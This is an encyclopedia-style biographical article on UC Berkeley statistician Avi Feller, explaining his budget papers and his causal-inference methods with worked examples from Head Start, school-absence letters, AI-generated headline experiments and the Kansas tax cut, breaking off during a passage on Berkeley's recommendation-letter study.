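# Avi Feller, statistician and policy scholar at UC Berkeley

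## Education, budget policy work and the move to Berkeley

Avi Feller is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, with posts in the Goldman School of Public Policy and the Department of Statistics. He works on programme evaluation, the use of statistics to find out whether a public policy changed anything, by how much, and for whom. His research includes randomized experiments, in which chance determines who gets a programme, and studies of laws and reforms that governments introduced without an experiment. He has also written on the fairness of algorithms, first those used to advise judges on bail and later large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. He did almost all of this work with co-authors.

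Feller came to statistics through politics and budgets, and knowing about his budget work makes the questions he later studied easier to understand.

### Yale and Oxford

Feller graduated from Yale in 2007 with a double major in political science and applied mathematics. In the autumn of his final year, he won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for two or three years of study at Oxford. The Yale Daily News reported that the selectors had picked 32 students from 896 applicants, and that five of the 32 were at Yale. Feller had already interned at the State Department on international environmental policy. He told the paper that he was "absolutely astonished" to be picked and that he planned to take a master's degree in applied statistics.

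He took the Oxford master's he had planned. The California Policy Lab, a research centre that works with government data, lists it between his Yale degree and his Harvard doctorate in a short profile, *Avi Feller*, which gives no years for any of them.

### Budget papers in Washington

By September 2009 Feller was writing for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute that studies taxes, public spending and their effect on low-income families. The center's page on him as a former staff member lists three papers but no dates of employment. One paper argued for keeping recent improvements in the Child Tax Credit, and the other two were about people with the highest incomes.

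In September 2009, Feller and Chad Stone wrote *Top 1 Percent of Americans Reaped Two-Thirds of Income Gains* for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, using an income series that the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez had built from tax records going back to 1913. Between 2002 and 2007, after inflation, average household income rose by $1,206 in the bottom 90 percent, $19,476 in the next 9 percent and $521,127 in the top 1 percent. For every 100 households, the bottom 90 therefore gained about $109,000 together and the next nine about $175,000, while the top household received 65 percent of the total gain of about $805,000, or roughly the two-thirds in the title. Over the same years, the top 1 percent's share of the nation's income rose from 16.9 to 23.5 percent, the highest since 1928.

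This figure depends on choices that Feller and Stone explain in their notes. They measured from 2002 because the real income of the top 1 percent bottomed out that year. Had they started from 2001, the top 1 percent would have taken 76 percent of the gains and the bottom 90 percent only 2 percent. Had they started from 2003, the shares would have been 59 and 20 percent. The result also depends on how income is defined. Piketty and Saez kept three versions of their series, which treat capital gains differently, and the top 1 percent's income share in 2007 ranges from 18.3 to 23.5 percent across them. The direction of the result is the same under all these choices, but the "two-thirds" is much more sensitive to them. Because the series ranks everyone afresh each year, the figure also compares two groups of households and does not follow one group over time.

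All of that describes who had how much, and it would be equally true whether the cause was tax law, the stock market or something else. Feller and Stone come closest to a causal claim near the end of the paper, where they report the view of Saez and the economist Lawrence Katz that only major policy shifts like the New Deal have kept income concentration from bouncing back after a downturn. Checking that claim would require knowing what would have happened to American incomes without the New Deal, which can't be found in tax records.

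In February 2010, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities published *Tax Rate for Richest 400 Taxpayers Plummeted in Recent Decades*, by Feller and Chuck Marr. The paper reported that the 400 taxpayers with the highest incomes paid 16.6 percent of their income in federal income tax in 2007, down from 30 percent in 1995. Their average income before tax grew from $68 million in 1992 to $345 million in 2007, in 2007 dollars.

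Those figures, too, are descriptive. But Feller and Marr also calculated that the fall in the tax rate saved each filer an average of $46 million, and they attributed the fall largely to the capital gains tax cuts that Congress passed in 1997 and 2003. The $46 million comes from applying the 13.4-point drop to the average income in 2007. It is therefore a counterfactual estimate, which assumes that the 400 filers would have had the same incomes in 2007 if they had paid the 1995 rate.

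Simple arithmetic supports part of the attribution. In 2007 the 400 got 66 percent of their income from capital gains and dividends, on which the top rate was 15 percent. For most of the 1990s the top rate on capital gains had been 28 percent. Taxing two-thirds of their income at a rate 13 points higher would raise their overall rate by nearly 9 points, which is most of the fall. The timing also fits, since two of the largest drops came in 1996–1998 and 2002–2004, just as the cuts took effect.

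The rest is harder to work out because people choose when to sell their assets, and a low tax rate is a reason to sell. At 28 percent, the 400 might have had smaller gains to tax. The group also changed from year to year. Congress had lowered the top rates on ordinary income in 2001 as well, and Feller and Marr wrote that this too had "undoubtedly" had a significant effect. None of this makes their conclusion wrong, and arithmetic gives most of the effect of a change in a tax rate, but nobody can calculate from the text of a law how much a preschool programme or a job-training course will teach people.

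Feller also worked as special assistant to the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. According to the California Policy Lab, he held both this job and the one at the Center before his doctoral studies. The published biographies do not give the dates of the White House job, the director's name, or the order of the two jobs.

### Harvard and the missing outcome

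Feller was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard by 2013, when he published a paper on the previous year's presidential election with the political scientists Andrew Gelman and Boris Shor. Rich Americans were more likely than poor ones to vote Republican, yet rich states leaned Democratic. Gelman and others had attributed this to differences within states, with income dividing voters sharply in poor, conservative states such as Mississippi and much less in rich, liberal ones such as Connecticut. Feller, Gelman and Shor tested this explanation in *Red State/Blue State Divisions in the 2012 Presidential Election* (2013), using exit polls and other surveys. The pattern was as strong as ever, but the explanation no longer seemed to hold. They called the analysis preliminary and suggested possible directions for a new explanation. The work was still descriptive, but like some of Feller's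 later research, it examined differences between groups that a single average conceals.

His main adviser was Donald Rubin, after whom many statisticians name the standard way of defining a causal effect. Rubin's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists Feller's thesis among those he supervised as primary or sole adviser. Luke Miratrix, who joined the Harvard statistics faculty in 2012, also counts Feller among his former doctoral students, so Rubin was probably not the sole adviser. Rubin and Miratrix taught a course on study design together in autumn 2013.

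The definition comes from Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments, and Rubin extended it in 1974 to studies without random assignment. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the programme and one without it, and the treatment effect is the difference between them. Suppose four people could take a job-training course and we knew what each would earn per month with and without it, though nobody could know both in practice.

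| Person | Earnings without training | Earnings with training | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,000 | $1,400 | $400 |
| Ben | $1,200 | $1,600 | $400 |
| Carla | $2,000 | $2,200 | $200 |
| Dev | $2,200 | $2,400 | $200 |

The average effect is $300. A real study would show only one of the two earnings figures in each row. If Ana takes the course, we see her $1,400 but can never observe the $1,000 she would have earned without it. So the last column is always blank, even with a perfect record of everyone's earnings.

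The obvious workaround, comparing people who took the course with people who did not, can give the wrong answer. Suppose Carla and Dev enrol, perhaps because better-paid workers hear about such courses first. The trained pair earn $2,300 on average and the untrained pair $1,100, so the course appears to raise pay by $1,200 a month, four times its true effect. If an agency instead sends the two lowest earners, Ana and Ben, the trained pair earn $1,500 on average and the untrained pair $2,100. The course then appears to lower pay by $600 a month, even though it helped everyone who took it.

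This is confounding. Those who got the treatment already differed from the others in a way that affects the outcome. It can be written exactly. With Y(1) for earnings with training, Y(0) for earnings without it, and "avg" for an average over a group:

avg Y(1) of the trained − avg Y(0) of the untrained = average effect on the trained + [avg Y(0) of the trained − avg Y(0) of the untrained]

The bracket is the gap that would have existed if nobody had been trained. When Carla and Dev enrol, the effect on them is $200 and the gap is $1,000, which add up to the false $1,200. When Ana and Ben enrol, the effect is $400 and the gap is minus $1,000. More data will not shrink the bracket, so if ten thousand people enrolled the way Carla and Dev did, we would get the same wrong answer with more confidence.

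Now let a lottery pick two of the four. There are six possible draws, all equally likely.

| Trained by lottery | Difference in average earnings, trained minus untrained |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −$600 |
| Ana and Carla | $100 |
| Ana and Dev | $300 |
| Ben and Carla | $300 |
| Ben and Dev | $500 |
| Carla and Dev | $1,200 |

The average of the six is $300, which is the true average effect. Any one draw can still mislead, and the table includes the two misleading comparisons from before, but the errors cancel across draws because high earners are as likely to land in one group as in the other. The estimates vary too widely to be useful with only four people, but with several thousand, a badly lopsided draw becomes very unlikely, and statisticians can calculate how unlikely.

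Researchers disagree about why this is so valuable. Aronow and colleagues argued in 2025 that experiments are special because of their statistical properties. *Why are RCTs the Gold Standard?*, a comment on their paper (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial), places the key difference in epistemology, meaning what a researcher can know. Both views fit the example. The errors cancel because the six draws are equally likely, which is a statistical fact. But a researcher who ran the lottery knows the draws are equally likely, while one who watched people sign up for a course has to assume something about how they chose.

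Even with a perfect lottery, a researcher can estimate the average gain of $300 but can't see that Ana and Ben gained twice as much as Carla and Dev. Feller's dissertation, *Essays in Causal Inference and Public Policy* (2015), examines how to study treatment effect variation, meaning differences in the effect between people or groups, inside a randomized experiment. It deals with two kinds. In the first, the effect varies with something the researcher could measure before the experiment, such as earlier earnings. This case is fairly tractable, since the researcher can compare trained and untrained low earners, who were still assigned by lottery.

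The other kind of variation is associated with something that happens after the lottery, such as whether a person finishes the course. The lottery doesn't prevent confounding here, because people who finish a course may be more determined than those who drop out, and comparing the finishers with everybody in the untrained group mixes the effect of that difference with the effect of the course. Feller applied his methods to data on Head Start, the federal preschool programme, where the results depend heavily on what care children would otherwise have had.

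### Berkeley

After Harvard, Feller became an assistant professor at the Goldman School. Peng Ding, who finished his Harvard doctorate in the same year, joined Berkeley's statistics department. Both kept working with their former adviser, Miratrix, who lists a grant of $803,246 that he held with them from July 2015 to June 2018. It came from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, and paid for work on how treatment effects vary in large education experiments, which continued the subject of Feller's dissertation. With a second grant, of $896,026, which ran from July 2020 to June 2023, Miratrix and Feller turned to improving methods for group panel data. These data track whole groups, such as schools or states, over time, and researchers often use them when nobody has run an experiment.

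The short biographies give different ranks for Feller. Rubin listed him as an assistant professor in February 2021. The California Policy Lab's profile has "associate professor" in its heading but "assistant professor" in the text, apparently because someone updated only the heading after a promotion. EGAP's *Avi Feller*, from a network of researchers who study governance and politics, lists him as an associate professor in both the Goldman School and the Department of Statistics, on a site with a 2024 copyright line. It is the most recent of the three, but it is not a Berkeley page and would not show a later promotion. None of them gives the date he arrived at Berkeley.

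In 2025 Feller was part of a team of nine, including Alison Gemmill, Suzanne Bell and Eli Ben-Michael, that won the American Statistical Association's Outstanding Statistical Application Award (*Awards and Lectures*, 2025). The team won for two papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, one on US abortion bans and fertility and the other on the bans and infant mortality.

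## Randomized trials and why effects differ between people

Random assignment lets researchers estimate a programme's average effect without confounding, but that average still depends on what people outside the programme got instead. Feller's early work on this problem used Head Start, a preschool programme that has served low-income families since 1965. In 1998 Congress ordered a national test of the programme. The resulting trial, the Head Start Impact Study, used lotteries in 2002 at centres with more applicants than places to decide which of 4,667 three- and four-year-olds would be offered a place.

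The offer of a place in Head Start raised cognitive test scores by roughly 0.1 standard deviations during preschool, but the gain faded by kindergarten. The Berkeley economists Kline and Walters (2015) noted in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* that scholars and policymakers generally read this as evidence that the program did not work.

But many of the children without an offer were in preschool too. *New Findings on Impact Variation From the Head Start Impact Study* (Morris, Connors and colleagues, 2018), whose nine authors include Feller and the education researcher Lindsay Page, reports that about 85 percent of the children with an offer attended Head Start. Fewer than 20 percent of the control group did, since they could still enrol at Head Start centres outside the study. But 90 percent of the children with an offer and 50 percent of the control group attended a childcare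 centre of some kind. So the offer moved at least 65 in every 100 children into Head Start but took only about 40 out of home care. The other 25 or so would have attended another centre without the offer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Head Start adds 0.2 standard deviations to the scores of children who would otherwise stay at home and nothing to the scores of children who would otherwise attend another centre. The average effect is 0.1 if the two groups are equally large, 0.16 if four-fifths of the children would otherwise stay at home, and 0.04 if only one-fifth would. These averages differ even though Head Start teaches each child the same amount in all three cases.

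### Sorting children by the care they would otherwise get

In *Compared to what?*, Feller, Grindal, Miratrix and Page (2016) set out to estimate the two effects separately. They could not just compare Head Start children with the control children who stayed at home, because families chose that care themselves and the comparison would reintroduce confounding.

They used principal stratification, which groups children by what they would do if they won the lottery and what they would do if they lost. Winning or losing doesn't change a child's group, so comparing winners with losers within each group is still fair. If an offer never pushes a child out of Head Start, or from one alternative to another, there are five groups. Statisticians call people who take up a programme only when they get an offer "compliers".

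| Group | Care with an offer | Care without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care compliers | Head Start | Home |
| Other-centre compliers | Head Start | Another centre |
| Always Head Start | Head Start | Head Start |
| Always another centre | Another centre | Another centre |
| Always home | Home | Home |

Researchers see only one of the two columns for each child, so a control child at home could be either a home-care complier or always-home. In the half of the trial that received offers, any child who stays at home must be always-home. If an unused offer has no effect on scores, researchers can count those children, average their scores and subtract them from the control group.

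Subtraction doesn't work for the compliers who got an offer, because both types are in Head Start and nothing marks them apart. In this invented example the two types are equally common:

| | Average score without Head Start | Average score in Head Start, if only home-care compliers gain | Average score in Head Start, if both types gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care compliers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
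| Other-centre compliers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both together | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The trial data give the bottom row, which is the same whether the home-care compliers got all of the benefit or half of it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to add information, commonly by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. If each type's scores follow a bell curve, the scores in Head Start are a mixture of two curves, and a computer can search for the pair that fits best.

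Feller and his co-authors used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for everything unknown, including each child's group, and updates it with the data. The model estimates the probability that a child belongs to each group, rather than assigning the child to one, and this uncertainty widens the range of plausible values for each effect.

Feller and colleagues found strong, positive short-term effects on receptive vocabulary (the words a child understands on hearing them) for the home-care compliers, but no meaningful effect for the other-centre compliers. They concluded that alternative care is a "potentially important" source of variation.

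### When the curves are too close together

The same year, Feller, Miratrix and two Harvard colleagues warned about mixture models in *Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone* (Feller, Greif and colleagues, 2016). They studied about the easiest case, in which the researcher knows the spread and relative sizes of two bell curves but not their averages. They generated thousands of artificial data sets from such curves and checked how often the standard method, maximum likelihood, recovered the true gap between the averages.

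The method often failed. With 200 people and group averages half a standard deviation apart, a large gap in most social programmes, the estimate was about equally likely to be roughly right, to have the wrong sign, or to "pile up" at zero, so that the two groups seemed identical. With a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimate was as likely to be negative as positive even with 5,000 people.

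The reason is in the formula for the variance of the mixture, where σ² is the variance within each group, π is the share of people in one of them and Δ is the gap between the averages:

total variance = σ² + π(1 − π)Δ²

When σ = 1, π = 0.325 and Δ = 0.5, the gap adds only about 5 percent to the variance, while the variance in a sample of 200 typically differs from the true variance by about 10 percent by chance. When the sample variance falls below σ², a single curve fits best and the estimated gap is zero. The variance also doesn't indicate which group has the higher average. That has to be estimated from the skew of the scores, which is noisier still and disappears when the groups are the same size.

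Bayesian estimates with common default settings had the same problem. Adding background characteristics did not necessarily help, and could make the problem worse without further assumptions. The authors recommend testing a grid of possible gaps against simulated data and reporting every gap that the test does not reject. This gives a range instead of a misleading single number.

This problem could affect the Head Start result. In the invented table, if both types really gained 0.1, their averages in Head Start would be 0.1 and 0.3. A pile-up would put both at 0.2, so the home-care compliers would seem to have gained 0.2 and the others nothing, which is the pattern in *Compared to what?*. The Head Start model was richer than the two-curve example, so this is a reason to check the result with a second method, not evidence that it is wrong.

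Kline and Walters supplied one by modelling how families choose among Head Start, other preschools and home care. They used differences in how kinds of families respond to a Head Start offer to work out how those choices relate to test scores. They estimated that about a third of compliers would otherwise have attended another preschool. Like Feller's team, they found large short-run gains for children who would otherwise have been at home and small ones for the rest, and they cited the agreement. This agreement makes a pile-up a less likely explanation, though both teams used the same trial and needed a model to go beyond what the lottery alone could show.

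Neither analysis proves that the alternative care causes the difference. Children at other preschools came from somewhat better-off families and scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher at the start. Morris and colleagues say that such methods cannot establish the cause, which would take a trial designed to vary the alternatives.

Kline and Walters also argued that the overall average effect is sometimes the right measure of Head Start's benefit. If a government expands the program and other preschools have room for everyone who wants a place, the benefit is the average gain over whatever each child would have had otherwise. Each child who leaves another subsidised preschool also saves public money there, which should be subtracted from Head Start's cost. They calculated that counting these savings raises the ratio of benefits to costs from about one to nearly two.

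Researchers who don't want to assume bell curves can instead estimate a range of possible effects. Miratrix, Feller, Page and two co-authors explained how in *Bounding, an accessible method for estimating principal causal effects, examined and explained* (2017). Their example was admission to early-college high schools, where students who were not offered a place went to other schools that varied widely in quality.

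### A test that needs no model

Researchers can also ask a more basic question, whether the effect varies at all. In the job-training example with Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, earnings range from $1,000 to $2,200 without the course and from $1,400 to $2,400 with it, so the gap between the lowest and highest earner shrinks from $1,200 to $1,000. If everyone had gained exactly $300, the gap would have stayed at $1,200. Unequal effects can change the shape of the outcomes as well as their average, and a lottery lets researchers compare that shape between people who were offered the course and people who weren't.

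Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Assume that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, say $300. Each person's missing outcome then follows by adding or subtracting $300.
2. Shift the treated group's outcomes down by $300 and measure the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions.
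3. Redraw the lottery thousands of times on a computer, using the filled-in outcomes, and measure the gap each time.
4. Count how often the redrawn gap is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a small one is evidence against a constant effect.

Nobody knows the true amount in step 1, and using the estimated average effect in its place can produce too many false alarms. In simulations with 100 people, strongly skewed outcomes and a truly constant effect, the false alarm rate was 15 percent rather than the intended 5 percent. Ding, Feller and Miratrix instead repeat the test for every value in a very wide confidence interval, keep the largest p-value and add a small correction. This lowered the false alarm rate to 4.5 percent.

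They applied it to vocabulary scores for 3,586 children in the Head Start trial. The p-value for a constant effect was 0.033, and 0.005 after they adjusted for background characteristics. They then let the effect differ by age, whether the child was learning two languages, and whether the child started with low academic skills. The p-value was 0.003, so those subgroups did not account for the variation.

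This is stronger evidence that effects vary than any single mixture model could give, but it doesn't show why they vary. Differences in alternative care could explain it, as could many other things. Whether effects vary also depends on the scale used to measure them. A course that adds $300 to everyone's pay gives lower earners a larger percentage increase, and for test scores it is hard to say which scale is the natural one.

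### Letters about missed school

Feller helped to run a trial as well as reanalysing one. While he was a doctoral student, he and Todd Rogers of the Harvard Kennedy School ran a pilot with about 3,000 households in Philadelphia. They then tested letters to the parents of students at risk of missing a lot of school. *Reducing Student Absences at Scale by Targeting Parents’ Misbeliefs* (Rogers and Feller, 2018) reports that parents of high-absence students in the pilot survey estimated their children's absences at 9.6 days on average, when the true figure was 17.8.

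The main trial covered 28,080 households and 203 schools in the 2014–15 school year. Rogers and Feller registered their analysis plan before seeing any outcomes and randomly split the households into four equal groups. Three groups got up to five letters over the year.

| Group | Average days absent | Students missing 18 or more days |
|---|---|---|
| No extra letters | 17.0 | 36.0% |
| Reminder that attendance matters | 16.4 | 33.0% |
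| Reminder plus the student's total absences | 16.0 | 32.4% |
| All of that plus classmates' typical absences | 15.9 | 31.9% |

The letters with absence totals cut absences by about a day, or 6 percent. Chronic absence fell by about 10 percent, or roughly 4 students in every 100. Each extra day of attendance cost around $6, compared with $121 to $500 for mentors and social workers. The comparison with classmates made more parents realise their child was missing more school than others, but had no detectable further effect on attendance. Harvard Magazine's *Trimming Truancy* reports that Rogers later found the same pattern with 20,000 families in Chicago and in ten California districts.

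A day is a small change for a student who misses more than three weeks, and Rogers and Feller found no effect on test scores. They had said in advance that they wouldn't be able to detect one, because the extra attendance would raise scores by only about 0.001 standard deviations and the trial couldn't detect effects smaller than 0.03.

They saw no meaningful variation in the effect by grade, gender, race or earlier absences. But the treated and untreated distributions differed by about a day in the middle and about half a day near the low-absence end. As with Head Start, there were hints of variation that the recorded characteristics did not explain.

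### Brothers and sisters

Each letter was about one student, so in households with several eligible students the researchers picked one at random. This let them see whether a letter about one child changed the attendance of another in the household. Statisticians call such an effect interference. The usual definition of a treatment effect rules it out by assuming that each person has only two potential outcomes, regardless of who else is treated.

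In *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016), Guillaume Basse, then at Harvard, and Feller worked out how to analyse such a design, using data on 8,654 students in 3,876 of these households. Each student in their setup has three potential outcomes: absences when the letters are about that student, when they are about a sibling, and when the household gets none. The primary effect is the average difference between the first and third outcomes, and the spillover effect is the average difference between the second and third.

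If the three figures are 16, 16.3 and 17 days, the primary effect is a reduction of 1 day and the spillover is a reduction of 0.7. A researcher who used the siblings as the comparison group, instead of the untreated households, would find a difference of only 0.3 days and miss most of the letters' effect.

Three outcomes are enough only under two assumptions. First, students in different households must not affect each other. This fails if friends skip school together, though Basse and Feller thought such influence mattered far less than influence within a household. Second, it must make no difference which sibling the letters are about. Otherwise a student with two siblings would have a separate spillover effect for each.

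Differences in household size also complicate the averages. When the letters name one student per household, a plain average over named students counts every household equally. A plain average over their unnamed siblings gives a family with four eligible students three times the weight of a family with two, because it has three unnamed siblings instead of one. Basse and Feller derived estimators that correct for this by counting either households or students equally, and they recommend reporting both.

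The spillover was roughly 60 to 80 percent as large as the primary effect under either weighting. Counting it cut their estimate of the cost of an extra school day from about $5 to about $3. It also meant the district had little reason to design a separate letter for families with several students. The trial can't show whether siblings influenced each other or parents became stricter with all their children. In Rogers and Feller's own analysis, the plain reminder had no visible spillover, though the estimate was imprecise.

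### Treatments written by AI

The absence trial compared three kinds of letter, whereas a company with a large language model can write hundreds of versions of a headline or advertisement in minutes. But the company doesn't gain any readers by doing so. With 10,000 readers, a test of two headlines shows each one to 5,000 people, while a test of 500 headlines shows each one to only 20, far too few to measure a small difference in clicks.

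*Leveraging semantic similarity for experimentation with AI-generated treatments* (Shi, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pooling data across texts with similar meanings. Feller wrote the paper with Lei Shi of Berkeley and three researchers at Adobe. An ordinary test treats 500 headlines as unrelated. The paper's method represents each one as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The estimate for one headline can then draw on data from readers who saw similar ones.

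Readers differ too, so the method also pools across similar readers. It gives each text a short list of scores and each reader a matching list of weights, then multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results:

effect of text z on reader x = g₁(z)h₁(x) + g₂(z)h₂(x) + …

If a headline scores 1 for conflict and 0.5 for surprise, and a reader's weights are 0.2 and −0.1, the effect is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The computer estimates the scores rather than using ones chosen in advance. It holds the readers' weights fixed while it fits the headlines' scores, then holds the scores fixed while it fits the weights, and repeats until neither changes much. For 50 headlines and 500 readers, this means estimating 1,100 numbers, two for each headline and each reader, instead of a separate effect for each of the 25,000 pairings.

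The team tested the method on 50 real headlines from the website Upworthy, with simulated readers and responses. With two scores per text, its error on new data was 0.0036, compared with 0.0080 for a simpler similarity method and 0.0104 for a neural network. With seven scores its advantage was smaller, at 0.0108 compared with 0.0136 and 0.0172. They also simulated a company that experiments for a while and then shows each reader the headline with the best estimate. When they left out the readers' characteristics, the losses from poor choices kept growing at a steady rate.

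These tests favour the method because the team generated the responses from the same kind of formula that the method fits. Real readers' responses may not follow such a formula. Two headlines can mean nearly the same thing and still differ in one word that makes people click, and pooling would blur that difference. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also use language models to study texts as treatments, but Shi and his co-authors note that an earlier version of that work did not cover effects that differ from reader to reader. Their own method assumes that readers don't influence each other, so if one reader passes a headline on to a friend, the analysis will miss its effect on the friend.

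## Measuring the effects of policies that were not randomized

Researchers could use lotteries to study Head Start and the school attendance letters because there were thousands of families to assign. But when a state cuts its income tax, the cut applies to everyone in the state at once. Researchers then have a single treated place and must estimate what would have happened there without the cut, using its past and data from other places.

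To estimate a policy's effect on one state, researchers could compare that state with a neighbour or with the average of all other states, but it may not resemble either. In 2003 the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the synthetic control method in a study of the economic cost of conflict in the Basque Country. A synthetic control is a weighted average of places without the policy. A computer picks the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to one, so that the average tracks the place with the policy as closely as possible before the policy begins. The difference between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

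The method depends on a close match over a long period. A mixture of states that tracked Kansas through two decades of booms and slumps probably shares whatever drives the Kansas economy, whereas a match over a few quarters could be luck. But sometimes no mixture matches well. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so if the treated state is richer than all the others, every synthetic control will be too low. Even a state that is never the richest or poorest can be hard to match, because the same weights have to fit every quarter. Abadie and his co-authors advise against using the method when the fit is poor.

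### Correcting a poor match

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018) proposed a method for such cases in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*. They fit the usual weights, use a second model to estimate the bias from the remaining mismatch, and subtract it. Eli Ben-Michael is a statistician, and Jesse Rothstein is an economist at Berkeley.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state cuts its taxes and two others do not. The figures are average incomes in thousands of dollars.

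| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Treated state | 52 | 57 |
| State A | 50 | 56 |
| State B | 40 | 41 |

The best synthetic control is state A alone, which starts 2 too low. It ends at 56, so the tax cut appears to have raised income by 1. But state A, the richer of the two comparison states, also grew faster. It was 10 ahead of state B before the cut and 15 ahead after it, so each extra 1 at the start goes with an extra 1.5 at the end. Without the cut, a state that started 2 above A should have finished 3 above it, at 59. The corrected effect is 57 − 59, or −2.

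The general formula is:

estimated outcome without the policy = Σ wᵢYᵢ + [m(treated) − Σ wᵢm(i)]

Here wᵢ is the weight on untreated place i, Yᵢ is its outcome after the policy, and m is a model's prediction of that outcome from earlier data. The first sum is the ordinary synthetic control (56 in the example) and the bracket is the correction (3). With the linear model that Feller and his coauthors recommend, the bracket is zero when the match is perfect, so the two methods agree.

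Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein studied the large income tax cut that Governor Sam Brownback of Kansas signed in the second quarter of 2012. Brownback argued that the cut would produce growth. The economy did not do well afterwards, but Kansas also had a drought and a decline in its aerospace industry. They used quarterly output per person in all 50 states, including 89 quarters before the cut. The ordinary synthetic control fitted poorly. In 2004 and 2005, it was 2 to 4 percent above Kansas's actual output per person, a gap about as large as the effect later estimated with it.

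The three also published free software for the method. Its guide, augsynth's *singlesynth vignette*, works through the Kansas data and gives these estimates, which are differences in logarithms and so only roughly percentages:

| Method | Average effect on output per person | Mismatch before the cut | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control | −2.9% | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| Augmented | −4.0% | 0.062 | 0.06 |
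| Augmented, also matching wages, employment and other characteristics | −6.1% | 0.054 | 0.11 |

The p-value comes from comparing the gaps between Kansas and its synthetic control after the cut with the gaps before it. All three estimates are negative, which counts against Brownback's prediction, but the largest is twice the smallest and none of the p-values is below the usual 0.05 threshold. How long the effect lasted is also unclear. In the second row's analysis, the 95 percent intervals for single quarters exclude zero from the third quarter of 2012 to the third quarter of 2014 and include or touch it after that. In the third row's analysis, they exclude zero through early 2016.

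As a check, the authors pretended that the tax cut had come in 2009, 2010 or 2011, and found effects near zero. This makes it less likely that the method produces false effects, but it can't rule out the drought as an explanation, because matching Kansas's past does not remove a shock that hit Kansas alone just as the tax cut began. The authors have to assume that later shocks were, on average, the same in Kansas as elsewhere.

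### What a negative weight assumes

The correction is equivalent to changing the weights. In the invented example, 59 is also 1.2 × 56 − 0.2 × 41, so State B now has a weight of −0.2. The new weights match the treated state's starting income exactly, since 1.2 × 50 − 0.2 × 40 = 52. A weight of one half means that a person or place counts half as much, and a weight of zero removes it, but *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) points out that a weight of −1 has no similar interpretation.

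The corrected estimate of −2 assumes that the line through states B and A continues beyond A. The data can't confirm this, because neither state started above 50. If growth levels off at higher incomes, and a state that started at 52 would have reached only 57 without the tax cut, then the tax cut had no effect. In that case, the corrected estimate would be further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate of +1.

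Ben-Michael and colleagues limit this extrapolation by using ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes. In the example, a penalty that halves the slope to 0.75 gives weights of 1.1 and −0.1, closes half of the gap in starting income and gives an effect of −0.5. They show that this is the same as penalising distance from the original synthetic control weights, so the weights change only as far as the better match justifies. To set the penalty, they leave out one pre-policy quarter at a time and check how well the other quarters predict it. For Kansas, the ordinary synthetic control used six states, and in the augmented version only Louisiana's weight was noticeably negative. Ridge regression on its own gave negative weights to many states.

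The correction performed well in simulations based on the same state data, removing more than 75 percent of the bias in the main simulation, though less when the data were noisier. But when the original match was good, too weak a penalty made the total error larger than with no correction, because the weights began to fit random noise.

Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, went further and penalised negative weights directly. Feller was on the team, as was Elizabeth Stuart, a statistician at Johns Hopkins. Their approach works with any estimate that is a weighted average of outcomes. In its simplest form, the computer looks for the weights that minimise:

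mismatch + λ × (sum of squared weights) + γ × (sum of the sizes of the negative weights, each multiplied by that observation's distance from the centre of the data)

The first term limits the bias from a poor match. The second limits noise, which grows when a few observations have very large weights. The third limits the bias that arises if the assumed straight line is wrong. When γ is zero, negative weights carry no extra penalty, and when γ is very large, no weights are negative. In simulations, any increase in γ made the estimates worse when the relationship was a straight line, but a moderate value worked best when it was curved.

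Since nobody knows in practice how close the relationship is to a straight line, the team recommends trying the whole range of γ and reporting how the estimate changes. They did this with a trial that assigned 1,271 people with opioid use disorder to methadone or buprenorphine. They estimated the effect on relapse among Hispanic women who had used amphetamines and benzodiazepines, few of whom were in the trial. With almost no penalty, the result matched ordinary linear regression and favoured methadone. As the penalty grew, the estimate moved towards zero and in some versions changed sign. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which drug is better for these women unless one assumes the relationship is linear, and the team advised collecting more representative data.

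### Letters of recommendation at Berkeley

Synthetic control belongs to a family of methods called balancing weights, which weight an untreated group so that its measured characteristics match those of the treated group. For Kansas, these characteristics were mostly past output, but in studies of thousands of people they can be grades, test scores or family income.

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020), in *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions*, used balancing weights to study a pilot at their own university. In the 2016–17 admissions cycle, Berkeley for the first time invited some applicants to send letters of recommendation. Supporters hoped letters would reveal promising students from unusual backgrounds, while critics worried students at poorly funded schools would struggle to get good ones. The University of California's faculty senate limited the use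 of letters before any results were available.

Two readers score each Berkeley application "No", "Possible" or "Yes". The university invited everyone whose first reader chose "Possible" to send letters, plus applicants whose records made that score likely. The second reader could see the letters. Of the 40,541 applicants in the study, 14,596 were invited and 11,143 sent letters. Directly comparing applicants who sent letters with those who didn't would be badly confounded, because 70 percent of the first group had a "Possible" from the first reader, compared with 4 percent of the second.

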